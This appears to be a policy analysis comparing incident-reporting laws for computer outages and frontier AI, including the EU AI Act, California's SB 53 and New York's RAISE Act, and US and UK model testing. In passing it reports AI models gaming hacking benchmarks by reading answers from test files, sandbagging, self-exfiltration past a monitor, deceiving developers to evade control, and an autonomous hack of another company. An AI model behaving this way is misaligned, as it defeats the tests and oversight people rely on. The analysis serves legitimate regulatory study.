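Governments want companies to report serious incidents so that others can prepare. The CrowdStrike outage is a good test of reporting rules because it was very harmful and few people dispute that it was an accident.

In the United States, the main law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It applies to organisations in fields such as energy, water, transport and health care. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) to put the law into effect. The rule would require these organisations to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

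The proposed rule defines a cyber incident as an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of information" or an information system, so an event must be unlawful to count. The incident is substantial if it seriously affects the organisation, for example by disrupting its business. The definition covers substantial incidents "regardless of cause", but CISA uses this phrase for the different ways an incident can happen, not to include accidents such as a faulty update. Its examples are all attacks or compromises.

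CrowdStrike's customers had contracted for its updates, so CrowdStrike almost certainly did not cause the outage "without lawful authority". The proposed rule also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner. CISA gives the example of a contractor who accidentally misconfigures a client's device and causes an outage, which is close to what CrowdStrike did.

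An organisation that reasonably believes an outage may have been caused by an unlawful act must report it, even without proof. Once it knows the cause, it has to report only if an unlawful act caused the outage. A hospital whose screens went blank on 19 July might have suspected an attack for a few hours, but CrowdStrike announced the cause long before the 72-hour reporting deadline.

Under CISA's approach, the agency could have received a report about an employee's probable mistake in Oldsmar, which hurt nobody, but none about the mistake that stopped 8.5 million computers. One of CISA's examples of a substantial incident is an event that significantly increases the chance of releasing a hazardous material used in water purification. On the first day, the city believed a hacker had caused such an event, so it might well have had to file a report.

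The rule is still not in force. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline. It held another series of public meetings in June 2026, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Others can report voluntarily on a new form, where they indicate whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat.

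The European Union's NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024, defines an incident much more widely, as any event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that depend on computer networks. Organisations covered by the directive must report any incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The event does not have to be unlawful, so an airline or hospital shut down by a faulty update would have to report it.

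The EU's NIS2 directive requires an organisation to send a first warning within 24 hours, indicating whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report giving the likely root cause within a month of that notification. Officials therefore learn of the outage before anyone has to settle its cause, and they can correct a first guess later.

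EU banks, insurers and other financial companies follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers events "unplanned by the financial entity" that compromise the security of its computer systems and harm its data or services. Security includes withstanding any event that threatens availability, so a crash can qualify. Companies must report only major incidents. A bank would usually have to report a faulty update that stopped a critical service for more than two hours and also met another threshold, such as affecting more than a tenth of the service's customers. A malicious intrusion that could lead to a loss of data counts as major without meeting those thresholds.

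| Rule | Who reports | Does intent matter? | Would a CrowdStrike-style outage count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Organisations in critical fields | Yes, the act must be unlawful | No, once the cause is known |
| NIS2 | Organisations in essential and important fields | Only as something to record | Yes, if the disruption is severe |
| DORA | Financial companies | It lowers the threshold for intrusions | Yes, if it stops critical services and meets the thresholds |

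The table shows how the rules would have applied if they had all been in force in July 2024, although none of them was. NIS2 and DORA each use one definition that covers both accidents and attacks, but each also requires or allows different treatment of the two. CIRCIA leaves out most accidents.

### Europe's telecom outages

European phone and internet companies have reported serious incidents of every kind for more than a decade. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sorts 188 incidents from 2024 by root cause. It measures the damage in user hours, the number of people affected multiplied by the length of the outage.

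| Root cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost | Average per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 million | 4.8 million |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 million | 11.5 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 million | 24.2 million |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 million | 12.3 million |

Malicious acts caused one incident in twelve, but on average each did more than twice as much damage as a system failure. They had little to do with hacking. Arson accounted for 93 million lost user hours, cut cables for 61 million and stolen cables for 30 million. Together these make up the entire total for malicious acts, so physical security would have been more useful against them than better passwords.

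Naydenov and colleagues attribute more than 500 million lost user hours in 2024 to faulty software changes, more than to any other technical cause. In 2023, faulty changes accounted for 2.7 billion of the 3.9 billion user hours lost in all incidents. The CrowdStrike outage was unusually large, but the type of mistake that caused it was common.

If Europe had followed CIRCIA's definition, authorities would probably have heard about only the 15 malicious incidents and missed 173 others, which accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the lost user hours. The long-term figures are similar, with system failures causing about 65 per cent of reported incidents from 2012 to 2024, human errors 20 per cent and malicious actions 6 per cent.

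These figures greatly understate the danger from spies and thieves. National authorities agreed to concentrate on outages, and 178 of the 188 incidents were outages. A spy who copies phone records wants the network to keep working, so the spying is unlikely to show up as an outage. The reports also cover only large incidents, and countries have changed their reporting thresholds, so comparisons over time are rough.

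ENISA's separate study of threats, which covers 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, gives a very different picture. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* reports that 60 per cent of the intrusions began with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Both studies can be right, but an official who read only the threat study might spend the whole budget on defending against hackers, while one who read only the telecom figures might neglect that defence.

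### Crash investigators and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aircraft accidents without first having to decide whether anyone caused them deliberately. Its purpose is to prevent future crashes, and its findings on probable cause cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that a crash was probably a deliberate crime, the FBI leads the investigation.

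The crash of TWA Flight 800 shows why it helps to keep both possibilities open. The plane exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and many people suspected a bomb or a missile. President Clinton appointed a commission on aviation safety and security the following month, and its first recommendations in September were mostly about terrorism. The FBI investigated for 16 months and found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB continued its own investigation and concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. Airlines now have to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable, which reduces a risk that screening passengers' bags would not have addressed.

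The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do something similar for computers. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year. It had to review "threat activity, vulnerabilities, mitigation activities, and agency responses" in significant cyber incidents. Its members came from government and industry and had other jobs. Unlike the NTSB, the board could not compel anyone to give evidence.

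The Cyber Safety Review Board's three published reviews were all about attacks or exploitable flaws. The first covered a weakness in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and the second covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. The third examined how Chinese hackers got into Microsoft's email service in 2023. The board found that avoidable mistakes by Microsoft had made the intrusion possible, so people could learn about carelessness even from its reviews of attacks.

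The Cyber Safety Review Board never reviewed the CrowdStrike outage. It arguably could have, because the presidential directive that defines a significant cyber incident does not require an unlawful act. But the order that created the board emphasized threats, which made an accident an unlikely subject, and the board's deputy chair had co-founded CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike published its own detailed analysis of the fault, but a company has less reason than an independent investigator to ask whether its products should have such deep access to customers' computers.

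In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had not finished its investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies.

### Whether reporting rules should cover every cause

Uncertainty about why a system failed is a good reason for reporting rules to cover every cause. An operator knows that a system has stopped long before knowing why, and if the rule is based on the damage, the operator can tell at that point whether to report. CISA accepts part of this argument, since its proposed rule would require reports of suspected attacks.

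A reporting rule that covers only attacks also gives companies that want to avoid reporting a reason to call an intrusion a technical fault, or to stop investigating before they find the cause. If they have to report serious outages whether attacks or faults caused them, they gain less by choosing one explanation over the other.

Many fixes also help with both accidents and attacks. A warning that one supplier's updates can stop thousands of hospitals would help a hospital prepare for a bad update or for an attacker who hijacks the supplier. American officials could learn about this dependence from CrowdStrike's mistake, before an enemy exploited it.

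The most practical objection to covering accidents is the number of reports it would add. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's summary of the debate, says companies already feared that the proposed definition would flood CISA with low-impact reports. If malicious acts caused only 8 per cent of serious incidents in other industries, as they did in European telecoms, a rule covering every cause would bring in about twelve times as many reports as one covering only malicious acts at the same threshold. The ratio is probably lower in industries that hackers target more often, but an analyst looking for signs of a new attack would still have more to read.

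A higher damage threshold would solve much of this problem. European telecom authorities passed on only 188 reports in 2024 because they left out the smaller incidents. But a high threshold suits accidents better than attacks, because a small intrusion can be the first sign of a large campaign, while a small outage usually isn't a sign of anything larger. DORA sensibly sets a lower threshold for malicious intrusions.

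Attacks also call for speed and secrecy. CISA wants to learn an attacker's methods quickly so it can warn other potential victims, and the victim may need to keep quiet while investigators watch the intruder. After a faulty update, however, the supplier should tell everyone at once. An agency that specialises in hackers may also know little about software testing, and employees, like laboratory workers, may hesitate to report mistakes to people looking for criminals.

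Supporters of a narrow CIRCIA can also point out that other American rules already cover some accidents. Phone companies must report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission whatever the cause, and banks must tell their regulators about serious computer failures within 36 hours, including those that follow a failed upgrade. CISA therefore has less reason to collect the same information. But these rules leave gaps, and no single agency would have received reports from all the airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres that the CrowdStrike update disrupted.

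On balance, the European approach looks better for serious outages, provided that officials record the cause separately and handle details of attacks more discreetly. It is too early to say whether NIS2 and DORA have made outages rarer, and the fall in lost telecom hours in 2024 came before either law could have had much effect. CISA could not adopt the same approach in its final rule, because the words "without lawful authority" come from the definition Congress chose.

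## How AI laws define the harms they cover

Lawmakers can define the harms an AI law covers by severity or by cause, the same choice faced by those who write reporting rules for computer failures. The European Union's AI Act mostly goes by severity. California and New York combine severity with a short list of things an AI model must have done. The same mistake by an AI system can therefore be a serious incident under European law but fall outside both state laws.

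### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, credit and policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. *For Policy's Sake* quotes the Act's aim as "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights", which does not depend on whether anyone intended harm.

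The EU AI Act requires a company that sells a high-risk system to assess the risks of its intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a term from product-safety law that does not require malice. The Act extends the term to misuse that results from a system's interaction with other systems. A recruiter who treats a rough score as a final decision would fit the definition. A fraudster might too, if the company could have predicted the fraud, but the duty mostly concerns accidents.

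The company must also make the system transparent enough for customers to interpret its output, and design it so that a person can oversee it. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, addresses both accidents and misuse but sets separate remedies for each. One paragraph requires systems to withstand errors and faults, and suggests backups. The next requires them to resist outsiders who tamper with training data or feed the system deceptive inputs. *For Policy's Sake* describes accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as the Act's core security obligations, which is only partly right because the rules on errors and faults deal with accidents.

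A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition applies whether or not anyone meant to cause the result. Sellers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but they have 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if it has disrupted critical infrastructure.

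### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on a model. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

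Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their computers from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

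| Risk | What the code covers | Accident or misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model enables attacks or accidents with such materials | Both, but mostly misuse |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Accident |
| Cyber offence | A model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks | Misuse |
| Harmful manipulation | A model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers | Mostly misuse |

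For each risk, a signatory has to estimate the danger, decide in advance how much it will accept, and add safeguards if a model exceeds that level. The code separates "safety mitigations", such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, from "security mitigations", which protect the model from theft. This division does not exactly match the one between accident and misuse, since refusing to help a terrorist counts as safety.

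The code's security measures also treat a model that copies itself out of the company's computers as an insider threat, alongside disloyal employees. This is sensible because restricting access to the model's files can stop both, although background checks work only on employees.

Ordinary mistakes are not among the four named risks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. A company could identify widespread errors by AI agents as one, but it has more discretion over whether to do so.

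### Catastrophic risk in California

California's *SB 53* (2025) opens with a finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The definition of catastrophic risk that follows is narrower than the finding.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

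- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This list leaves out most ordinary malfunctions. Suppose an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line by mistake, and 60 hospital patients die in the blackout. The agent has neither helped build a weapon nor evaded anyone's control. A person who made the same mistake might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, but that crime is not on the list. The deaths would probably fall outside the definition, no matter how many people died.

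The list also leaves out some misuse. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition might not cover an attack on a hospital in which a criminal directs the model step by step. The European code would cover that attack as cyber offence.

California also exempts information that is publicly available from other sources and lawful activity by the federal government. It does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. The single-incident requirement could exclude many small harms. If criminals used a model to commit 20,000 separate frauds of $100,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

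### What developers have to do and report

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it uses, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The framework must also address the danger that a model will get around oversight during internal use, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of that danger, normally every three months.

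In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The state can fine a large company up to $1 million for breaking the company's own framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards and does not let officials stop a release.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

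| Incident | Condition for reporting | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes model weights without permission | Someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result | Misuse |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm has occurred | Misuse or loss of control |
| Developers lose control of a model | Someone dies or suffers bodily injury | Accident |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Accident |

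Under SB 53, only the rule on deception lets officials learn of a danger before it has hurt anyone. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was injured, and by then it might not be able to connect the injury to the theft. The European code instead asks signatories to report a serious security breach within five days, including the theft of weights or a model's escape with them.

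SB 53 uses a slightly broader definition for employees, which also covers thefts of weights that lead to property damage or loss. This definition helps determine which staff are protected as whistleblowers, but it does not change what the company has to report.

The state's reporting form must include fields for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not require a field for whether anyone caused the event deliberately. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. Unless officials choose to record the cause, readers may not be able to tell whether accidents or attacks are becoming more common.

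### New York's version

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the law New York first passed set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the National Law Review, the incidents that had to be reported included the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use of a model. These were reportable even if nobody had been hurt. The legal definition covered both accidents and hostile acts but listed them separately, much as the Pentagon's definition of a weapon failure does.

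In 2026 the legislature replaced that text with California's definitions. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same three routes to catastrophe and four incidents as California's law, so New York gave up early warning of theft for consistency with California. The legislature also copied California's finding about catastrophic risks but left out the words about malicious uses and malfunctions.

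New York's law still differs from California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, and that the act lacks California's protection for whistleblowers. The short deadline suits an attack in progress better than a mistake the company would rather hide, which may come to light only through a whistleblower.

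### What is in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of New York's RAISE Act, so developers there do not yet have to comply. Illinois has enacted a law similar to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it takes effect in January 2027 and that its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later.

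In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state rules for frontier models, but also an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks.

Congress could override the state laws, and members have drafted at least two bills that would. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a proposal that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that the proposal would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and that its ban on state action would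 cover laws "targeting the development of AI models". SB 53 and the RAISE Act both seem to fit that description.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators want the Senate bill to include a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws. A duty of care normally means taking reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, so it could apply to the careless developer and to the mistaken power-grid agent, which California's list misses. SB 53's findings mention "due care", but the law does not impose a general duty to take it.

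Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so California's law still applies. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Even if the state laws survive in only a few places, they may affect how developers operate elsewhere. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

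### Three test events

Three hypothetical events show what these definitions cover. In the first, a model helps a user plan a biological attack. In the second, an AI agent deletes a company's records by mistake, with no attacker involved. In the third, a model gets around its developer's limits while the developer's staff are using it internally. The results for California also apply to New York from January 2027.

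| Event | EU: must the developer prepare for it? | EU: must the developer report it? | California and New York: must a large developer prepare for it? | California and New York: must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological attack | Yes | Yes, if it leads to serious harm | Yes, if the help is expert-level and could lead to mass harm | Probably only after mass harm |
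| Accidental deletion of records | Partly, depending on how customers use the agent | Only if it leads to serious harm | Probably not | Probably not, unless it counts as loss of control and injures someone |
| Evasion of limits during internal use | Yes, though it is less clear for a model the company never releases | If the model escapes or causes serious harm | Yes | If the model deceives the developer and raises catastrophic risk, or injures someone |

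All the laws require developers to prepare for the biological attack, but none clearly requires them to report a plot that fails. If the developer notices the conversation and the police arrest the user in time, nothing has yet led to serious harm. California's threshold of more than 50 casualties also excludes fairly large attacks. The 2001 anthrax letters killed or sickened 22 people, although the cost of cleaning contaminated buildings might have met the property threshold.

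The laws protect least against the accidental deletion. In Europe, coverage depends on where the agent was working. If it were part of a high-risk system, the rules on errors and human oversight would apply once they take effect. If it wiped a hospital's records and patients were seriously harmed, that would count as a serious incident. The hospital would also have to report a severe disruption under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, whatever the developer did. In California, the deletion would probably fall outside the definition even if it cost $2 billion, because the agent had permission to use the system and the deletion was not one of the listed crimes.

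One reasonable defence of this omission is that the company using an agent decides what the agent can delete and whether to keep backups, so it may be better placed than the developer to prevent the loss. Contracts, negligence law and sector regulators also deal with ordinary errors. But only the developer can see that the same fault has affected hundreds of customers, and SB 53 gives the state no way to learn this.

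The American laws cover evasion during internal use best. They mention it directly, and officials can learn about a deceptive model before it does damage. However, a developer might not have to report a model that openly used a badly configured password to leave its test environment, because the model might not have deceived anyone. In Europe, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but one of its recitals says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It is therefore unclear whether those duties apply to a purely internal model.

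Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a recent event that combined features of the last two cases, an "inadvertent and autonomous hack" of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. California's SB 53 lists cyberattacks without human oversight, but treats them as a catastrophic risk only if they could cause mass harm. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the hack under SB 53 unless it injured someone or the models deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

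In response to the hack, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Like other shutdown mechanisms, this power would help against both accidents and misuse.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the order in which protections take effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as hiring and policing moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

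The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and on AI-generated sexual images of children. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

The Act now protects people harmed by deliberately faked images, but people wrongly rejected by faulty hiring software must wait another year for the rules on testing and oversight. From those dates alone, a reader could conclude that the EU cares more about misuse than accidents.

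A simpler explanation for the timetable is that a company can obey a ban as soon as it knows what the ban covers, but needs technical standards to meet the high-risk duties. To show that a hiring system is accurate and robust, for example, it needs to know how to measure accuracy and how much is enough, and the European standards bodies were late in finishing those standards. The original Act also put the bans first, in February 2025, well before the high-risk duties.

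The postponed duties cover more than accidents, since they include the requirement to resist tampering and other attacks. The rules for general-purpose models, which cover loss of control as well as weapons and hacking, were already in effect. The Omnibus is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers prefer to fight misuse.

The choice of legal tool can favour one risk over the other. A legislature can ban deliberate misuse, but to prevent honest mistakes it has to require testing, training and good design, and those requirements take longer to specify. If lawmakers under pressure pass whatever they can pass quickly, people will tend to get protection from misuse first, even if nobody intended this.

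New EU product-liability rules, which member countries must apply by 9 December 2026, will reduce the gap a little by treating software as a product. People will be able to claim compensation when defective software injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data, without having to show that the maker was careless. Data used for professional purposes is excluded. The rules give companies a financial reason to prevent accidents but do not specify how.

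### Safety and security as separate legal categories

Some writers think lawmakers should separate AI safety from AI security. *For Policy's Sake* criticizes regulators for often putting both in "one conceptual bucket", citing officials who treat adversarial testing as purely a security measure even when it is meant to protect people from harm. A company could then satisfy the rules with good cybersecurity while doing little about a model that behaves badly on its own. The paper also warns that companies could meet the Act's vague requirement for "sufficient" transparency with plausible explanations that do not reflect how a model actually works.

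Lin and colleagues similarly argue that safety rules should emphasise testing before release, and that security rules should set standards for cybersecurity and incident response. They also point out that the measures can conflict, because heavy training against attacks may make a model less accurate or less fair when nobody is attacking it. A regulator who required a single score for "robustness" might miss this conflict.

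The proposed boundary is hard to draw, though. *For Policy's Sake* defines security as protection from malicious people, but its examples include stopping autonomous agents from copying themselves, which need not involve a malicious person. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, uses the common distinction between malicious and non-malicious input and gives another difficult case, in which a user asks a chatbot for something without knowing that its designers meant to forbid it. Systems also refuse harmless requests, so honest users learn to rephrase and try again, which can look like an attack.

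Rescorla's advice works for both accidents and misuse. Because nobody can fully predict an AI agent's behaviour, the best current practice is to assume that it will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. An agent without permission to delete backups cannot delete them by mistake or by following instructions in a malicious email.

Supporters of harm-based definitions can reply, as they can for computer outages, that companies often have to report an event before they know its cause. For reporting, this argument is stronger than the case for separating accidents from misuse. The EU's definition of a serious incident can cover the power-grid mistake, but California's doesn't cover it because it requires a listed cause as well as a certain level of harm.

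Another weakness of a purely harm-based definition is that it applies too late. Stolen weights, a foiled plot and a near miss may all deserve a report although nobody has been hurt, and officials can identify them only by describing what happened. The European code is the best of the texts on this point, combining the Act's general list of harms with a specific duty to report serious security breaches. Safeguard requirements need to separate accident from misuse even more clearly, because a rule that only requires developers to "mitigate catastrophic risk" lets them decide how much to spend on preventing theft and how much on preventing their own errors.

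SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, any changes needed to the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not require the department to review the definition of catastrophic risk or the list of reportable incidents. New York's new oversight office has more freedom because it can impose additional reporting requirements. Before the first reports arrive in January, it could ask developers to state whether they suspect an accident or a deliberate act.

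## How governments and AI companies decide on testing and release

In the United States and Britain, AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Even California's SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a release. Government institutes test some models before release, usually by agreement with the developer. Their choice of tests matters because a test of hacking ability shows what a criminal could do with a model, but not what the model might do unprompted.

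### The UK institute's new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. To an engineer, the new name would suggest a move from preventing accidents to stopping hostile people. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave only examples of misuse, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* concluded that the institute would now devote itself to countering "AI cyber threats".

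Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its publications mostly support this claim. Ten days later, in a written statement reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2025), he repeated a warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk. Cyber misuse, criminal misuse and dual-use science are mainly about what people might do with AI. "Autonomous systems" covers both misuse that escalates out of control and AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. "Human influence" ranges from deliberate persuasion to users' emotional attachment to chatbots. "Societal resilience", added in 2025, is the closest to ordinary accidents because it includes overreliance on AI and unreliable outputs that endanger people's health.

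The autonomous systems team uses STPA, the safety technique that Young and Leveson extended to security. It has also built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one test, the model has to do a legitimate job while copying a model's weights out of the system without a second model noticing. The team also plans tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do.

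A separate team at the AI Security Institute works on the risk of AI pursuing a harmful course of action outside human control. The institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* warns that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond AGI. The institute also funds outside research on misuse and loss of control, according to its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*.

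The new name therefore describes the institute's work poorly. It could still matter if money runs short, because a minister could cut the research on loss of control and still deliver everything the press release promised.

### The US centre and the classified cyber tests

In June 2025 the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to check foreign AI systems for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior". The statement does not mention loss of control or ordinary errors.

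CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has done some work on how models behave by themselves. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs of a well-known hacking benchmark. Kouremetis then gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and found far more cheating. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but solved the task honestly only 26.1 per cent of the time. In the other passes, they searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. Strict instructions and warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but some warnings made four of the models cheat more.

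Cheating of this kind can spoil a test for misuse. An official who saw only the 41.5 per cent would overestimate how much the models could help a hacker. Even an institute concerned only with misuse would need to study how models behave when nobody is trying to do harm.

The American government became more involved in testing AI models in 2026, after some, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, as Mondaq explains. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for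 up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It has no provision for a model that malfunctions or attacks someone unprompted.

US officials finished designing voluntary AI safety tests by 3 August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own models had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Tests of hacking ability are relevant to such accidents because a model that cannot hack cannot do it by accident. But two equally skilled models may differ greatly in how often they go beyond their instructions, and a test of skill alone would not show the difference.

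The American tests may also cover unintended behaviour, but the public cannot check whether they do. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The government has good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but it could publish a list of the risks it tests for without helping an attacker.

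### The International AI Safety Report

The UK institute also provides staff for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report separates misuse from accidents by dividing the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability and loss of control.

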